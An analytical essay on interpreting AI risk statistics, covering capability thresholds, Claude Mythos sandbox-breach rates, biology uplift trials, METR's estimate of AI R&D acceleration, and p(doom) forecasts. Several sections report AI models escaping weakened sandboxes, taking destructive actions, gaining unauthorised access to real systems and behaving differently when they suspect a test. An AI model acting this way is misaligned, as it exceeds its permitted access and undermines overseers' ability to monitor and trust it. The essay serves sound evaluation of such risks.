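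Even careful readers can be puzzled by the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic is treating as if it had. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, on the discussion site EA Forum, was "slightly confused" about it. The difference mattered there because the discussion was about whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise.

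Few cases of this mistake are documented, and there is no clear example from a politician. There is also no clear example of the opposite mistake, assuming that a model below the threshold has no dangerous ability at all. That assumption would be wrong for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic judged to be sufficiently far below the threshold even though it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons.

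### The case for acting on a line

A laboratory either adds a safeguard or doesn't, so it needs a threshold for adding one. If it chose the threshold only after seeing the results, it would be under commercial pressure to set it just above its newest model's results. After two and a half years with thresholds, Anthropic (2026) reported that they had pushed it to develop better filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

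Such a policy is meant to prompt action before there is certainty. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Waiting for proof may also be futile. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

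A lower probability should be enough to justify safeguards when the possible harm is larger. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent the $10 billion of damage that a model above the capability threshold would otherwise cause. They are worth their cost whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 0.1%, so a laboratory that was 99% sure its model was below the threshold should still add them.

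The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early tests, with equally robust safeguards. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. That is a reason to make the filters more precise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have waited.

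### One label for very different models

The main drawback of a threshold is that models barely above it and far above it get the same label. Under a precautionary rule, some models below the threshold get the label too. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 as a precaution, to Opus 4. Its 2026 policy plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 for models that could help develop entirely new weapons, which is a much higher threshold. Those protections would cover more uses, but someone who knew only that a model had ASL-3 safeguards couldn't tell which threshold had prompted them.

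Adding levels reduces this problem. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's tracked and critical levels give a rough idea of how far a model's capabilities have advanced, as a two-row exceedance table would. But each level still covers a wide range, and each new threshold is another point at which the evidence may be unclear.

Anthropic often found the evidence unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act. A precautionary label gives a laboratory good reason to protect its own model, but it gives a government much weaker evidence of whether the danger is real.

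The same difficulty arose with the threshold for automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage rather than rely on that determination alone. The rewrite later that month relied even less on such determinations. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of a later Claude model's safety tests, describes less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on its overall risk.

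### Fewer sandbox breaches and a worse risk rating

An overall risk rating has its own problems, as Anthropic's recent Mythos models show. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. It also tested how often the model broke the limits of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, rightly presented these results as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

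The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. If the scenarios were independent, Anthropic would need about 120,000 of them for each model to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3% reliably. The rates also apply only to the weakened sandbox, so the 39% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 broke its limits in ordinary use.

The percentage counts every scenario with a breach once, whether the model opened a harmless file or used a password to damage another system. Total harm depends on both the rate and the average harm per breach. Mythos 5.2's rate is about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's, so it would do as much harm if its breaches were on average about 13 times as damaging. Nothing suggests that they were, but the rate alone can't rule it out.

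This is a practical concern because more capable models can do more damage when they misbehave. *Overview*, from the same online summary of safety tests, describes Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Its rate of destructive actions had fallen to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier, but Anthropic argued that the model's greater ability made the rare failures more serious. Each destructive action would have to be about 31 times as harmful for the total harm to stay the same.

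The risk rating and the breach rate have moved in opposite directions. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low", a lower rating than Mythos 5.2 received, although Mythos 5 broke the sandbox's limits far more often. The 39% comes from the November comparison, so Anthropic may not have had that figure when it rated Mythos 5. The rating rose with Mythos 5.1, the version in between, and Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty.

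Greater uncertainty can justify a worse rating even if a model's behaviour has improved, for the same reason that model A in the table gets stronger safeguards and model B doesn't. Anthropic had another reason to be uncertain about Mythos 5.2, because suspicion that it was in a test appeared in its outputs more often than in those of other recent Claude models. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere.

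Anthropic's reports consider severity, but mostly in broad categories. The main claims about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, express likelihood and size in words, without numbers. According to the report, unknown "severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious and general tendency to act against the developers' intentions, is very unlikely, and safeguards will probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder or already known problems. The report also rates the "expected harm" from known misalignment as low. Because expected harm combines probability and size, a low value could mean either frequent trivial harm or a very small chance of disaster.

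Anthropic sometimes rates the severity of individual incidents. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated this "low severity". A breach rate would not show how serious the incident was.

Rates are least informative about rare, serious events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents in about 141,000 records of tests where internet access had seemed possible, a rate of one in 47,000. It found the fourth in records that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records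 of many kinds and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. Dividing the four incidents by this larger total gives a rate of one in 120 million. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from adding records of work where such an incident was unlikely or impossible, which does not make the four incidents any less serious.

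## Uplift studies: whether AI helps and by how much

AI laboratories' thresholds for biology depend on how much a model helps a person who would otherwise struggle. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance, and the most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign some of them to use the AI. The control group has ordinary internet access, because people without AI can still use a search engine. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and scorers mark the results without knowing who had the AI. If the groups are large, differences in talent and experience roughly even out, so any sizeable gap between the groups probably comes from the AI.

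Such a trial gives a success rate for each group, an estimate of the difference between the rates with an interval around it, and a p-value for that difference. Short summaries often report only whether the difference is statistically significant, meaning the p-value is below a set level, usually 5%. But if few people in the trial succeed, even a large effect may not reach significance.

### Four successes against five

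In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked independently for eight weeks with minimal guidance (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

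The five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The table adds the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
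|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks, a difference far from significant (p = 0.76). The AI group's success rate was about a fifth lower (a ratio of 0.79), but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

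### What the trial could have detected

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result at the usual 5% level. If 12 people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 2.4 times the internet group's, and the summary would still have read "no significant difference".

A trial's *power* is the chance that it will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. Hong and colleagues put the power at about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would have missed an effect of that size about two times in three. They put the power at 73% if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

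The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected 12% and 27%. One of the trial's co-authors writes in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

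The forecasters certainly overestimated how many novices would finish. Their forecast of a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. It is less certain that they overestimated the help from AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside the main result's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, although the rest of the trial's data suggest that this estimate was also too high.

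The paper itself treats a statistically insignificant result as if it showed no effect. It states that participants who used AI more "did not perform better", and presents this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But in its cell culture estimate, heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The data are too sparse to show whether heavier users did better.

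### An estimate of 1.4-fold

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all (a ratio above 1) at 85.5%.

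If the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, the same interval implies about a 41% chance that AI raises success by more than half and about a 13% chance that it more than doubles success. A journalist could correctly report either an 85% chance that AI helps novices in the laboratory or an 87% chance that it doesn't double their success. Active Site's "some confidence" that there was no large effect is reasonable, but someone responsible for preventing a biological attack may not want to ignore a 13% chance of a doubling.

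A ratio also doesn't show how many more people succeed. Multiplying by 1.42 would raise a success rate from 7% to 10%, or from 55% to 78%. In the post for METR, the co-author gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. That gain would more than triple the success rate for the full set of core tasks, but for cell culture it would be only slightly larger than the AI group's existing lead of almost 14 points.

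That cell-culture result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Among all participants, the AI group's success rate was 1.25 times the internet group's (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the ratio was 1.28 (p = 0.025). The effect was almost the same size in both analyses, but only the second was significant. The first is the safer comparison, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

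The results on separate steps look more impressive. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A lead on at least 21 steps would happen about once in 180,000 tries if each step were an independent coin flip, but the steps aren't independent, because a group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead at later steps. Like a win rate, the count also doesn't measure how large each lead was.

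The paper's abstract adds that AI probably helped people get further in every task, with probabilities between 81% and 96%. These are the probabilities that AI helped at all. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, so a reader might mistake 96% for a sign of a large one.

### Written plans and laboratory work

In 2025, Anthropic ran a much shorter trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and found an uplift of about 2.5-fold for Claude Opus 4. This doesn't conflict with Active Site's 1.4, because the two ratios measure different things. Anthropic compared the average marks that graders gave to the written plans, so a rise from 20% to 50% of the available marks would be a 2.5-fold uplift, whether or not anybody could carry out the plans. Active Site compared the shares of people whose laboratory work passed a test.

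Other evidence from written or computer-based work also favours AI. Scale Labs reports that novices with AI consistently outperformed novices limited to internet search on computer-based biology tasks, and beat trained experts on several tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Much of this advantage disappeared in the laboratory. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that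 AI would have helped them.

The trial may also understate what AI can do for a skilled user. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. The result covers only novices using mid-2025 models, which newer models have far surpassed. The METR post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and proposes repeating such trials about twice a year.

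### Measuring time instead of passes

Some uplift trials avoid a pass mark by measuring how long people take. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether 16 experienced software developers could use AI for each task on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save time and afterwards still believed it had. Reporting only how often AI made a task faster might not have shown whether developers gained or lost time overall. METR (2026) reported newer data on how AI accelerates software developers in its February progress report.

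Even an exact figure for how much AI speeds up individual developers wouldn't show how much faster their company produces better AI. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to run.

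### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of the whole company. METR couldn't randomly assign half of Anthropic to work without AI, so it compared the company with its own past. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025.

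METR added that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, but it attached no confidence level to this range. It did give a 95% interval for a narrower question, the growth of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, which makes an informal judgment look like a statistical result.

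The missing level affects any probability that a reader works out from the range. Suppose the speed-up follows a log-normal distribution and that 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval. Then the mean and spread of the logarithm are

μ = (ln 1.3 + ln 3)/2 = 0.680

σ = (ln 3 − ln 1.3)/(2 × 1.96) = 0.213

and the chance of exceeding a threshold t is Φ((μ − ln t)/σ). The first column of probabilities in the table uses these values. The second treats the same range as an 80% interval, which is at least as natural for figures that "would not surprise" someone, and the third uses the 95% interval for the benchmark scores.

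| Speed-up of more than | 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval | 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 as a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 90% | 80% | 97.5% |
| 2x | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| 3x | 2.5% | 10% | 0.8% |

On the first reading, Anthropic has very likely sped up by more than half and is very unlikely to have more than tripled its pace. Headlines based on each of these statements could give readers opposite impressions of the same estimate. If the range is instead an 80% interval, the chance of a speedup above 3x quadruples, while the chance of one above 2x hardly changes because 2x is close to the middle of the range.

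The 56% is sensitive to a small choice about the shape of the curve. The benchmark interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, even on a logarithmic scale, but the formula ignores this and places the median at 2.05. If the median is 1.9 and the upper half is wider, the chance of exceeding 2x drops to 40%, which is too low to say that Anthropic has "probably" doubled its pace.

None of these columns captures all of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the benchmark interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

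Chan and Huamani (2026) open their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. They mention later that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Someone who read only the opening might imagine twice as many new models, or models twice as useful, though nobody is on record making that mistake.

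### Evidence that readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

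The redactions matter most for the claim that AI caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark scores, but they can't examine much of the evidence behind the 80% guess. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Its team was not unanimous about the doubling.

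### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A doubling matters because it is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Brinsa notes that the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

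A reader of the public sentence could easily have pictured a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the best estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is similar to that in the table, the chance that the speed-up is above 2 is a little under 50%. That chance would be lower if Anthropic was right that the estimate was probably too high, but the likely speed-up would still be close to 2.

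Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that by early November Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic may well have sped up between August and November, but the change in wording doesn't show by how much. "Not yet", "imminently" and "already" could all describe a figure that stayed within a few per cent of 2.

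### From a doubling to self-improvement

Several commentators connected METR's estimate with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors, which then build even better ones faster. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, took the report to mean that recursive self-improvement was much nearer than people had believed. Mowshowitz wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement was perhaps less than a year away.

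Cotra sets out the reasoning in most detail, starting with how much faster the researchers must be working. In the earlier example of Anthropic's threshold, doubling the pace meant multiplying the effective size of models by 81 a year instead of 9. If algorithms and computing power used to contribute a factor of 3 each, and computing power still contributes only 3, algorithms must now contribute 27. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

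Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in the polls.

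The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take only about five times as much labour if labour matters twice as much as computing power, but 27 times as much if it matters half as much. Cotra says the figure could plausibly be substantially higher or lower than tenfold.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead convert METR's doubling and its guess of 80% into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone (about 2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Largely because of METR's report, they now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

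The 1.7x should have an interval too. Applying the same conversion to 1.3 and 3 gives a contribution from AI of between 1.2x and 2.4x, even if the 80% is exactly right. Lifland and colleagues fit their main model to 1.7x, which leaves out much of METR's uncertainty.

A doubled pace today also doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. If Anthropic stays at twice its old speed, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate in three years, but if its speed doubles again each year, it will make 14 years' worth. The first year is the same in both cases. Cotra says the prediction of superintelligence within a year applies only "if acceleration compounds".

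*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, gives one reason to doubt that it will. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and then kept rising at a steady rate. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores bend once in a similar way in late 2025, so the company may have received the same one-off boost later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now.

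dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This fits the published points quite well, and would mean that some of the apparent doubling in pace was a single step up. METR had argued against a jump alone, partly because newer unreleased models continued the faster trend.

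Evidence besides the doubling also supports further acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Lifland and colleagues calculate that even without further acceleration, the recent pace of progress would probably be enough to reach their milestone by the end of 2027. However, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic researchers described only "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

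## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

People who fear that AI could end in disaster often estimate the probability of that outcome, called *p(doom)* ("probability of doom"). This is a crossing probability, but people often quote it without stating the threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment (people losing control of their future for good) or the broader category of existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). Some forecasts instead use a large death toll as the threshold.

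These thresholds don't all lie on one scale. AI could take permanent control without killing anyone, while a war involving AI could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in control. Without a definition of doom, a p(doom) of 10% therefore doesn't show even roughly how many people might die.

### One label for several events

The definition of catastrophe can shift within a single document. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but its footnote defines the term as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which need not involve extinction. The paper lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10–20%. The percentages alone don't show whether Hinton changed his position or answered two different questions.

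Surveys at least publish their questions. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The table lists two questions from the 2023 survey alongside statements by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the first survey question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the other question and the statements together as evidence of concern.

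| Source of the estimate | Threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | at least 10%, according to 38% of respondents |
| Bengio | "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Amodei | "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |

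Only the first row comes close to defining its threshold. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes gave extinction as an example, so each researcher had to decide what else was bad enough. It also assumed that AI will outperform humans on all tasks, which makes its answers hard to compare with the others. DailyAI reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

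Those shares are percentages of people, which readers can also mistake for probabilities of disaster. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% prioritized existential risks. This result doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is almost certain to happen.

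BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* misreports the survey as finding a 5% chance that AI "will cause human extinction". The 5% covered either extinction or disempowerment, so the researchers' estimate for extinction alone could be well below 5%.

### A catastrophe and extinction by 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about two thresholds on almost the same scale. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI and other risks. They discussed the questions in teams and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so participants earned points for predicting one another's answers.

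The median forecasts come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. A catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of catastrophe, which gives a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

| Date and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
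|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI experts | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| By 2050, superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| By 2100, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| By 2100, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did. They gave extinction a 3% chance, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the two groups' forecasts imply fairly similar chances that a catastrophe would end in extinction, so most of their disagreement about extinction comes from how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A reader who saw only the extinction forecasts could wrongly conclude that the experts mainly expected worse catastrophes.

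In their forecasts for 2050, the two groups disagreed about severity as well as probability. The experts thought a catastrophe was about seven times as likely as the other group did, and their figures imply that a catastrophe, if it happened, would also be about five times as likely to end in extinction. The groups' agreement about severity in the 2100 forecasts therefore does not hold in general.

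The last column is also less reliable than the others. The tournament didn't ask for the chance of extinction given a catastrophe, so the column divides one median by another, which can mislead. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 4%, 10% and 20%, and extinction at 2%, 1% and 10%. Dividing the median for extinction (2%) by the median for catastrophe (10%) gives a 20% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, but two of the three forecasters would put that chance at 50%. An extinction that took longer than five years also might not count as a catastrophe, although this probably makes little difference.

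The participants who best predicted the other forecasts were more optimistic about how severe a catastrophe would be. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82%, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters, but their median chance of extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the full group's. The top fifth was only 16 people, so this is weak evidence about who is right, but it shows that forecasters can roughly agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree sharply on the chance of extinction.

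Hadshar also lists forecasts from outside the tournament. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance that AI would reduce the population by more than 10% was 3.99% and the chance that it would cause extinction was 1.9%, so nearly half of such catastrophes would end in extinction. An earlier estimate from the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom was a 5% chance that a superintelligent AI would kill a billion people and the same chance that it would cause extinction, which implies that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

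The same comparison includes an estimate from Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, of about a 14% chance that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause more than about $1 trillion in damage by 2070. Hadshar explains the different definition in a footnote, but anyone who looked only at the percentages might take the 14% for the chance of a tenth of humanity dying.

Forecasts can also differ in their assumptions. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who responded, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. A p(doom) given without such a condition could therefore be misleading by a factor of four, even with a precise definition of doom.

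### "Half as dangerous as nuclear weapons"

One threshold isn't enough to compare risks, because their ranking can change with the severity of the outcome. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice the 2.13% for AI. But they consider extinction by 2100 more likely from AI (0.38%) than from nuclear weapons (0.074%). Their figures imply that fewer than one in 50 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes.

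Hadshar reports both sets of figures in the post, but at one point concludes that superforecasters think AI is "half as dangerous as nuclear weapons". This confuses probability with magnitude. The superforecasters judged AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but danger also depends on how many people a catastrophe kills.

The forecasts give rough bounds on the expected death toll from each risk. A catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, and an extinction kills almost everyone. Weighting these minimum tolls by their probabilities gives an expected loss of at least 0.56% of humanity from AI and 0.47% from nuclear weapons. If every catastrophe killed nearly everyone, the expected losses would be about 2.1% from AI and 4% from nuclear weapons. Either risk could therefore have the higher expected toll, and determining which would require forecasts for thresholds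 between 10% and extinction.

Most of the disagreement about engineered pathogens is over severity, the opposite of the disagreement about AI. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.8% and of extinction at 0.01%, while experts on biological risk gave 3% and 1%. The experts thought a catastrophe about four times as likely, but extinction a hundred times as likely. By the experts' figures, a third of such catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 80 by the superforecasters'. More evidence on whether terrorists could start a pandemic would therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

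### A fivefold rise in the chance of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's later work on biology shows how a relative increase in probability can sound like an increase in harm. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

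At a constant rate, this would mean one such epidemic every 67 years instead of one every 333 years. "Five times the risk" here means that an epidemic is five times as likely. The study's figures don't show whether an epidemic that AI helped cause would kill more people than one without AI.

Suppose such an epidemic would kill a million people on average. Raising the annual chance from 0.3% to 1.5% then raises expected deaths from 3,000 a year to 15,000. The same fivefold rise in probability could also come with a change in the average death toll. If AI mostly helped less skilled attackers, whose epidemics killed half as many people, expected deaths would be 7,500 a year. If it helped attackers choose far deadlier viruses and the average toll rose to 10 million, expected deaths would reach 150,000 a year, 50 times the original 3,000.

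*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates both the probability and the death toll of epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people and start with an attack by one person or a very small group. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning. The annual chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, while the estimated toll of each epidemic stays at 2.5 million deaths. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

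Multiplying the probabilities by 2.5 million gives about 3,750 and 25,000, which are larger than Righetti's totals. The difference is probably because Righetti's totals are the middle results of simulations with very uncertain inputs. The likely range for the higher total is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. The sevenfold increase comes entirely from the probability, which readers can see because Righetti lists the deaths per epidemic separately.

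TIME covered the institute's study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". TIME correctly described an increase in likelihood but didn't mention the threshold of 100,000 deaths. Many readers will associate "pandemic" with COVID-19, which according to Righetti caused about 20 million excess deaths, 200 times the threshold. Nobody is on record reading the fivefold rise as a rise in deaths.

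TIME also presented a conditional forecast as a claim about the present. It had some reason to, because OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the test in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. But the participants gave the 1.5% figure before they knew about o3, and the institute had not yet asked them again. They might have changed the figure after learning how badly they had misjudged AI's progress.

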